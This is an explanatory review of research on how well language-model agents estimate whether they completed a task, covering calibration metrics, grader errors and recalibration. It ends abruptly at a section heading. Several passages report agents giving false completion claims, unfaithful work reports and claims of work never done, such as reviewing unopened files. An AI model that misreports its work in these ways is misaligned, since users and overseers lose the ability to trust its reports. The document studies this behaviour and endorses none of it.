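# How Well Language-Model Agents Judge Whether They Completed a Task

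## What it means for an agent to judge its own success

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. On its own it can only write, so developers make it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's files, and running it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next instruction. Some agents now work like this for hours without a person watching each step. They have to judge for themselves whether they can do the task, whether their current approach is working, and when the work is done. Researchers measure how accurate these judgments are by comparing them with an independent assessment of the result.

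Suppose a manager asks an agent to correct a wrong total for the northern region in the quarterly sales report and save the report to the team's shared folder. The agent looks up the underlying figures, recomputes the total, edits the report, saves it, and replies that the corrected report is in the folder.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. One model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, its actions and everything those actions returned. A grader then decides whether the attempt completed the task, and its decision is called the success label.

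Developers train a language model partly by imitation. It learns to predict the next piece of text, first in a vast body of human writing and then in examples of good answers and tool use. They also train it by reward, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. When the score depends only on the final result, an agent that succeeds gets the same score whether it was certain of success or expected to fail.

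An agent's closing message may not match the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In the report task, the agent might have saved the file to a folder of the same name in its own workspace and still sent the manager the same reply. An agent makes a completion claim when it stops and declares the task done. The claim is a false completion if the grader marks the attempt as failed.

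*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between developers and coding agents, describes a case in which a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and stated that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user objected. Its routine threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

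A mistaken belief about success differs from a report of work that never took place, such as a claim to have reviewed files the agent never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set out to count those claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The two errors can occur separately, since an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and, as Yang and colleagues note, can also describe successful work inaccurately.

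### When the agent judges, and in what form

Before the attempt, the agent has read the manager's request and perhaps glanced at the report, and a sound judgment can prevent an attempt that would fail. During the attempt, it may have found two spreadsheets with different figures and picked one, but it can still ask for help or start again. Afterwards, the file is saved, and the remaining question is whether anyone should rely on it.

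Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, built an experiment around these three moments. Their "before" agent could read the task and browse the code, but could not run or change anything. They collected estimates during the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and afterwards they showed an agent the finished change, already applied to the code. They write the quantity of interest as

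P(agent succeeds on *t* | *I*),

where *t* is the task and *I* is the information available when the question comes. The right answer depends on *I*. Before the attempt, the estimate has to cover all the ways the work might go. Afterwards the work is fixed, and the only doubt is whether this particular result is correct. An agent could say 60% before and 5% after and be right both times. In principle extra information can only help a judge that uses it well, which makes it an interesting question whether agents do.

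Estimates made before a task are hard to separate from estimates made during it when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted advance estimates on short coding tasks, but a reasoning model could solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving a number. They therefore set the reasoning budget to zero, so their advance estimates for those tasks describe models without their usual hidden reasoning.

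The judgment also takes different forms. One is a stated probability, as when the agent says it is 80% sure the report is right. Researchers can ask for this probability at any moment and score it against outcomes with measures such as expected calibration error and the Brier score. Agents give such probabilities only in experiments, because nobody asks for them in ordinary work.

The decision to stop, by contrast, occurs in every run that the agent ends itself, and it is binary. An agent that is 70% sure and has no further way to check may reasonably stop, as may one that is 99% sure. A high rate of false completions therefore does not by itself prove that agents are overconfident. They may also have a low threshold for stopping, or a harness that gives them no way to hand over work with a warning.

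The agent can also check its own work by reopening the saved file, adding up the regional figures again or listing the contents of the shared folder. These checks bring in information from outside the model, so they can be much better evidence than its opinion. But the agent chooses what to check. Recomputing the total will not reveal that the file is in the wrong folder, and if the agent started from the wrong spreadsheet, the new total will match the old one even though both are wrong.

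How closely a model's decisions follow its stated probability of success is partly an empirical question. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of small contracts that each paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the series went on, although its stated probabilities fell only a little. The researchers attributed this to risk aversion and found the models' choices broadly rational given their stated probabilities. Stated probabilities are therefore related to decisions, but a researcher cannot infer one from the other alone.

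### Which "self" is doing the judging

Studies of self-assessment differ in which agent they ask. In the multi-step experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the agent doing the work answers within its own run, after each tool call and again after it submits, with its earlier steps still in view. Kaddour and colleagues start a separate agent on the same underlying model, with its own instructions and read-only tools, and give it the task, the partial record or the finished change. For the sales report, the first approach would ask the agent that made the edit whether it worked, while the second would open a new session with the same model to review the file.

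A model can judge its work in the conversation that produced it or in a fresh one. Both count as self-judgment in the sense that the same trained parameters produce the work and the verdict, but they are not interchangeable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write a fix for a software problem in a single action and then rate its correctness from 0 to 10. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a random working fix receives a higher rating than a random broken one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.99 when the model was given the fix to review in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. AUROC fell mostly because models rated broken fixes higher when those fixes were in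 their own earlier output.

The 0.99 should not be taken as typical, because fresh reviewers do far worse on the larger, multi-file changes that Kaddour and colleagues used. The direction of the gap is still useful, because it suggests that a study relying on a fresh copy may make agents look like better judges than they are in the middle of their own work.

### Where success labels come from

All of these measurements depend on the grader, which for coding tasks is usually a set of tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects and the fixes people wrote for them. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that it hasn't broken the rest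 of the program. The agent's attempt counts as a success only if every test passes.

Other graders inspect the state of the system after the agent stops. For the sales report, a script could open the shared folder, look for the file and compare its total with the correct one. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, checks files and application settings this way, and WorkArena checks records in business software. When the result is an answer or a long visual record, the grader may be a person or another language model.

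Each of these can be wrong. The manager never specified a filename, so a script that looks for one particular name would fail an agent that did everything asked of it. OpenAI found this fault in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that software engineers had already screened. One problem requires a tool to read type hints in Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. Of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had material faults in their tests or descriptions. These were hard cases, so the percentage does not apply to the whole subset, but the roughly 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of it.

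Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, gets 50 right, and knows exactly which ones, so it estimates a 100% chance of success for those and 0% for the rest. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of the correct attempts, the recorded success rate is 40% while the agent's average estimate is 50%, and the agent appears overconfident by ten percentage points. Its AUROC, with ties counting half, falls from 1 to about 0.92. The agent could not raise that figure by judging correctness better, because its judgments are already perfect. Graders that accept incomplete work have the opposite effect and make unjustified confidence look accurate.

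SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark from which Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks, has errors of both kinds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct work and some because they check too little. This makes the study's numbers less reliable but doesn't overturn its main finding that the agents were overconfident. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished changes a 73% chance of success on average, while the recorded success rate was 35%. Even if every broken task had hidden a success, adding 30 points to the recorded rate would give only 65%. The other two models in the study also remain overconfident after this crude correction, though Claude Opus 4.5 does so by only about four points.

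Graders for web and desktop tasks have similar trouble. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected valid work. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. For example, one task required the battery level of a virtual machine that reported no battery. The study found no errors in WorkArena's record checks across 24 runs, but WebArena's checks rejected valid work in five of 23. Because the sample included only recorded failures, the study can't show how often graders pass runs that should have failed. Some errors are also invisible in the scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran but whose output looked like an ordinary result.

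### Judging the judges

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, the most detailed attempt to build a better grader for web tasks. The verifier makes a series of calls to a language model. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because a model that wrote and applied the criteria in one step tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores each criterion both with and without the screenshots to reveal claims that the screenshots don't support.

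The verifier returns a process score, which measures how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met, and an outcome label, which records whether "a reasonable user" would "consider the task done". If the shared folder were locked and the agent said so, the agent could get a full process score and still fail on outcome. A success label normally refers to the outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome labels with human labels on 140 runs labeled by their own experts and 106 labeled by annotators from an outside firm, Browserbase. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The table also shows the share of human-labeled failures that each verifier passed and the share of human-labeled successes that it rejected. WebJudge and WebVoyager are earlier verifiers, shown with their original models.

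| Verifier | Runs | Kappa | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Internal | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge | Internal | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier | Internal | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | Browserbase | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | Browserbase | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

A stronger model alone does not close the gap. With GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, WebVoyager passed only 10% of the failures in the internal set, but it rejected 44% of the successes, and kappa rose only to 0.43. The Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of the runs that people accept, so it would often mark an agent's correct completion claims as false.

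Human labels are not a fixed standard either. Pairs of Browserbase annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about as well as they agreed with the verifier. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. One annotator had given credit to an agent that found a list of neighborhood maps but never gave it to the user. Rosset and colleagues take the changes as evidence that the verifier catches failures people miss. Examples like this one support that interpretation, but some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study cannot distinguish deference from real corrections.

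The choice of grader can matter more than any difference between agents. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the built-in verifier passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. An agent that estimated its chance of success at 75% on average would be almost exactly right according to the first verifier and 37 points overconfident according to the second. Developers also use graders' verdicts as rewards in training, where a lenient grader reinforces work that only looks finished.

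## How success estimates are scored

Each graded attempt pairs the agent's estimate *p*, between 0 and 1, with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers summarize these pairs with a few scores. An agent can do well on one score and badly on another, because some depend on how high the estimates are and others on their order.

Calibration is about level. An agent is calibrated if 70% of the attempts it rates at 70% succeed, and likewise for every other value. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write this as

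E[*Y* | *f*(*X*)] = *f*(*X*),

which means that among cases with the same estimate *f*(*X*), the average outcome *Y* equals that estimate. Discrimination is about order. An agent discriminates well if its successes get higher estimates than its failures, whatever the numbers themselves are.

The simplest measure of level is overconfidence:

overconfidence = mean estimate − success rate.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out here. An agent that gives 100% to half its tasks and 0% to the rest, and succeeds on half of each group, has an overconfidence of zero although both of its estimates are 50 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting attempts into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and measuring the gap in each bin:

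ECE = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |mean estimate in the bin − success rate in the bin|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each of the *N* estimates with its own outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

AUROC uses only the order, over all pairs of one success and one failure:

AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures).

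*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) gives the same formula for medical tests, where each pair consists of one sick patient and one healthy patient.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks and estimates a 73% chance of success on every task. Its overconfidence is 38 percentage points. Each success adds 0.27² to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.73², which averages to 0.372. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure are tied. A forecaster that estimated 35% for every task would be perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be lower, at 0.2275. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, because giving every task the same estimate doesn't separate successes from failures.

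The table adds two more forecasters for the same 100 tasks. One splits the tasks into two groups and gives every task its group's actual success rate as the estimate. The other gives every success a higher estimate than every failure, but all its estimates are unreasonably high.

| Estimates | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.372 | 0.50 |
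| 35% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 60% for 50 tasks (30 succeed), 10% for the other 50 (5 succeed) | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| 95% for every success, 90% for every failure | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.527 | 1.00 |

ECE does not distinguish between the two calibrated forecasters, although only one is useful for choosing tasks. The last forecaster has the best AUROC but the worst Brier score.

The Brier score combines level and order, and a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them again:

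Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared difference between each estimate and the success rate of the group of attempts that received it. Resolution is the average squared difference between those groups' success rates and the overall success rate, so it grows as the estimates better separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and the forecaster has no influence on it. The sum is 0.144 − 0 + 0.2275 for the agent that always says 73%, and 0 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 for the two-group forecaster.

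*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows this trade-off in real data from small models answering 842 questions. Verbalized confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because the estimates clustered near the overall success rate.

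The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across benchmarks. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent next to anything in the table. It is more useful to compare an agent's score with that of a constant forecast of the success rate on the same tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, the real agent behind the 73% example, does badly by this standard. Kaddour and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.40 for its estimates of finished changes, while the constant forecast would score 0.2275. Even saying 73% every time would have scored better, at 0.372. The agent's estimates varied from task to task, but the variation tracked success so weakly that it made the score worse.

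*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the standard ECE calculation also overstates calibration error, especially with many bins or few samples. The success rate in each bin is estimated from a few attempts, and chance deviations in either direction count as error. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that makes ten estimates at each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% has a true calibration error of zero, but its measured ECE will average about 0.10. ECE also changes with the number of bins. For one signal, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. Small differences in ECE between agents on 100 tasks are therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

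### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, shows this with a short decomposition. Let *q* be the true probability of success and *c* the stated one. With probability *q* the attempt succeeds and costs (1 − *c*)², and otherwise it costs *c*². The expected cost is

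*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the stated confidence *c*. The term (*c* − *q*)² is zero only when *c* = *q*. In the running example, stating 73% when the true probability is 35% adds 0.38² = 0.144 to the expected score, raising it from 0.2275 to 0.372.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the score were the absolute difference |*c* − *y*|, where lower is better. Its expected value is *q* + *c*(1 − 2*q*), which is smallest at *c* = 0 whenever *q* is below one half. A forecaster that believed success was 35% likely would therefore get its best expected score by reporting 0%. This matters most when developers use a score as a training reward, because training on the absolute difference rewards a model for reporting more extreme probabilities than it believes.

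Scoring agents raises a further problem because researchers can ask for an estimate at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the common shortcut of averaging a run's estimates and taking the Brier score of the average is not proper for the sequence. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% at the start and 80% after a useful discovery. Honest reports average 65%. If the agent instead reports 100% at the later step, the average is 75%, which has a better expected score because it is closer to 80%. The paper proposes scoring each step's estimate separately against the final outcome and adding the scores with positive weights chosen in advance, so that only honest reporting at every step gives the best expected score.

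A run may stop at a step limit before anyone knows its outcome. In one analysis of 308 runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this happened to 145 of them. Those runs were three times as long as the completed ones, though the agent's average confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Dropping the stopped runs would leave apparently easier tasks. Many benchmarks count them as failures instead, which is reasonable if finishing within the limit is part of the task.

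### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration passes every estimate through a function fitted to attempts with known outcomes. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))),

where *s* is the original score and *a* and *b* are the two fitted numbers. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single constant, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this to be often the most effective method for image and text classifiers, despite being the simplest.

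These methods correct the level of the estimates. For the agent that always says 73%, the best possible recalibration changes every estimate to 35%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.372 to 0.2275. Berta and colleagues define calibration error, for any proper score, as the improvement from the best possible recalibration. By that definition, all the error of the forecaster in the table's last row is calibration error, because a function that maps 95% to 100% and 90% to 0% would make its forecasts perfect.

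Applying a strictly increasing function to the estimates doesn't change their ranking, so AUROC stays the same. Attempts with equal estimates also remain tied, so a forecast that is always 73% still can't distinguish between tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. With an AUROC of 0.58, however, the recalibrated estimates can vary only slightly around 35%. Raghu and colleagues found a similar result on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where their agent's stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. They used a logarithmic score, which is also proper and penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. The raw estimates scored 5.66 units below a constant forecast of the average success rate. After Platt scaling they scored only 0.008 above it, so they provided almost no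 information beyond that average. AUROC changed by only 0.010.

Correcting an agent's success estimates requires outcomes from similar tasks. A correction fitted to tasks where the agent succeeds 35% of the time would make its estimates much too low on tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time.

### What a pooled AUROC mixes

Most studies compute AUROC over attempts at many different tasks. Even if recalibration fixes the level of the estimates, this pooled AUROC can be high for reasons that have little to do with judging an attempt. Hathidara names three things that can raise an estimate in the right direction: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end.

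Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the effect of difficulty with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved the easy one in 9 of 10 attempts and the hard one in 1 of 10. Imagine a monitor that never looks at a run and simply gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 10 successes and 10 failures, so 100 pairs:

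- In 81 pairs, a success on the easy task meets a failure on the hard one, and the monitor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, and the monitor gives a tie.
- In 1 pair, the lone success on the hard task meets the lone failure on the easy one, and the monitor ranks them wrongly.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task and 10% of an equal number at another, a monitor can score well by giving every attempt its task's success rate. Among pairs of one success and one failure, it ranks the success higher in 81% and ties in 18%. Ties count half, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same estimate. The monitor is also perfectly calibrated, so checking calibration does not reveal this problem. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of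 50%.

With more tasks, the imbalance grows. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write pooled AUROC as

*A*(pooled) = *w* × *A*(within) + (1 − *w*) × *A*(cross),

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. In the two-task example *w* is 0.18. In their collections of real runs it was below 0.0007. A monitor could go from guessing to perfection within every task, by adjustments too small to affect comparisons between tasks, and its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

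A step's position in its run can mislead in the same way. Hathidara tested an agent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. About 20% of its attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failures ran much longer. A late step was therefore probably part of a failure. A baseline that used only the step number, giving later steps lower scores, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. The baseline still scored 0.750 within tasks, but its pooled score fell to 0.499 when only the first three steps were counted.

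Hathidara therefore reports four versions of AUROC:

| Version | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any successful step against any failed one | Task difficulty, progress of the attempt, position in the run |
| Between-task | The same, with each estimate replaced by the average for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Successful against failed attempts at the same task | Progress of the attempt, position in the run |
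| Depth-matched within-task | The same, at the same step number only | Progress of the attempt |

Researchers have to choose when to request an estimate by counting steps from the start of the run. If they request it 25% of the way through, the amount of work already done reveals how long the whole run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61. A published failure predictor that they rebuilt scored 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen a similar amount of the run.

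The choice between pooled and within-task AUROC depends on the decision the estimates will inform. A manager with time to check only twenty of a hundred finished reports benefits from knowing which tasks were hard, and pooled AUROC reflects that knowledge. Someone deciding whether to stop a run in progress needs within-task discrimination, the ability to distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found to be weak early in a run.

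Comparing an agent's success estimates across attempts at the same task requires repeated attempts, and only tasks with both a success and a failure count. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has only an 18% chance of producing both outcomes in two attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. Kaddour and colleagues scored one attempt per task for each model, so their AUROC figures cannot separate a model's knowledge of task difficulty from its judgment of the attempt.

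### What 100 tasks can show

Even the success rate is uncertain with 100 tasks. The usual standard error for 35 successes in 100 is √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or about 4.8 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals built from this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples and here runs from 26% to 45%. An agent that always estimates its chance of success at 73% is therefore between 28 and 47 points overconfident, so 100 tasks are enough to show that it is overconfident.

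They are far too few for fine distinctions in AUROC. For a judge that merely guesses, with *S* successes, *F* failures and no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC is

√((*S* + *F* + 1) / (12 × *S* × *F*)),

which is 0.061 for 35 successes and 65 failures. Pure guessing will thus land anywhere between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such studies. For a judge with some skill, Cho and colleagues give several variance formulas. One of them, leaving out a small correction for ties, is

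variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*S* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*F* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / [(*S* − 1)(*F* − 1)],

where *A* is the AUROC, *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). An AUROC of 0.62 then has an interval from 0.50 to 0.74.

Kaddour and colleagues got nearly the same interval by bootstrapping, that is, redrawing the tasks at random many times and recomputing the score each time. For GPT-5.2-Codex, AUROC was 0.62 before the attempt (interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). These results are consistent with no difference between the two, and both intervals extend to about 0.50 or lower, where 0.50 is the score expected from random guessing. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 tasks.

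Collecting more estimates from the same run adds little information because they all share a single outcome, so fifty steps are much closer to one observation than to fifty. Both Hathidara and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. therefore resample whole tasks, with all their attempts and steps, when they compute confidence intervals. Within-task scores are the least precise, because they can only use tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Hathidara tested the untrained ALFWorld agent on 128 tasks, but only 20 had both. The agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.70.

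## What studies of single answers found

Researchers developed many of the methods now used in agent studies by testing models on questions with one short answer, such as trivia, exam questions and arithmetic. Much of that work dates from 2022 and 2023, when models were far weaker than they are now. Agent studies still use its prompts, and it provided early evidence of how training affects a model's confidence.

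### P(True) and P(IK)

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so researchers with access to these probabilities can measure its confidence without asking how confident it is. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Nearly all their experiments used models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

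On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave each letter closely matched how often that option was right. Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Evidently a model can compare concrete options without being able to judge one answer on its own merits. An agent that has finished a task usually has only its own result to judge.

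P(True) measures a model's confidence in its own answer. The model answers a question, then receives the question again with its answer and labels the answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems, missing-word puzzles and short programs. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers overall.

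Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily. A model's own answers are harder to judge because it tends to rate even the wrong ones as plausible. When a model was shown five of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them, its judgments improved considerably on short answers, but less on programs and word problems.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate the model makes before answering. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and calculated the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone.

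The table shows how well P(IK) worked after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question. Neither training set included the word problems. For these scores, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct.

| Questions | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
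|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by whether the model could answer them, but the probabilities themselves were badly off. Training on a broader set of questions mostly corrected how high or low they were overall. On questions that asked for a missing word, P(IK) was low for almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving 50% every time.

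A high P(IK) could mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, to estimate P(IK). The models had learned from different text, and the researchers compared their estimates on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model A could answer. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each particular model knew, but the effect was small.

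### How later training changed confidence

After pretraining a model to predict text, developers post-train it to be a helpful assistant. In 2023, post-training usually included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave the four options closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterwards they matched much less closely. The model probably hadn't lost knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

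A better explanation is what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining scores a model's probabilities with a proper score, the logarithmic one, but preference training does not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this on three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one also trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a third, which had further training on preferences between answers. Step-by-step reasoning could also break calibration. According to the paper's theory, a model is calibrated when it can estimate how likely each possible answer is before it starts to write. A model that first has to work out the answer, as agents nearly always do, can't yet make that estimate.

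Some of the loss of calibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature setting, which spreads a model's probabilities out more evenly, largely restored an RLHF model's calibration on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a reference to cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21% to 7%. These methods correct the level of the model's confidence estimates. The effects of rewarding only correct results are a separate question, and they matter more for current agents.

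If post-training distorts a model's internal probabilities, asking the model to state a probability might work better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on five chat models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They could not read the internal probabilities of most of the models, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer instead. They compared this share with the probability that the model stated alongside its answer. In another version, the model gave four possible answers, each with a probability, and the one it rated most likely counted as its answer.

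These results are for 1,000 school science questions. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain as researchers gradually discard the least confident ones, so it depends on how the confidence estimates rank the answers as well as on overall accuracy.

| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated, one answer | ECE, stated, four answers | Selective accuracy, ten samples | Selective accuracy, stated, four answers |
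|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

When models had to name alternative answers, their stated probabilities came much closer to their actual accuracy. This did little to help them rank correct answers above incorrect ones, as selective accuracy hardly changed for the two GPT models and fell for the other three. On trivia, calibration improved greatly even when models gave only one answer, with GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.078 to 0.024. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not improve the stated probabilities.

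A later paper, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found that internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on 2,487 medical exam questions. Every model typically stated a confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, but the internal probability of the chosen answer was above 80% significantly more often when the answer was right. The earlier study is often cited as evidence that stated confidence is better than internal probabilities. The two results are compatible, because good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination between right and wrong answers.

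### People and models before and after a task

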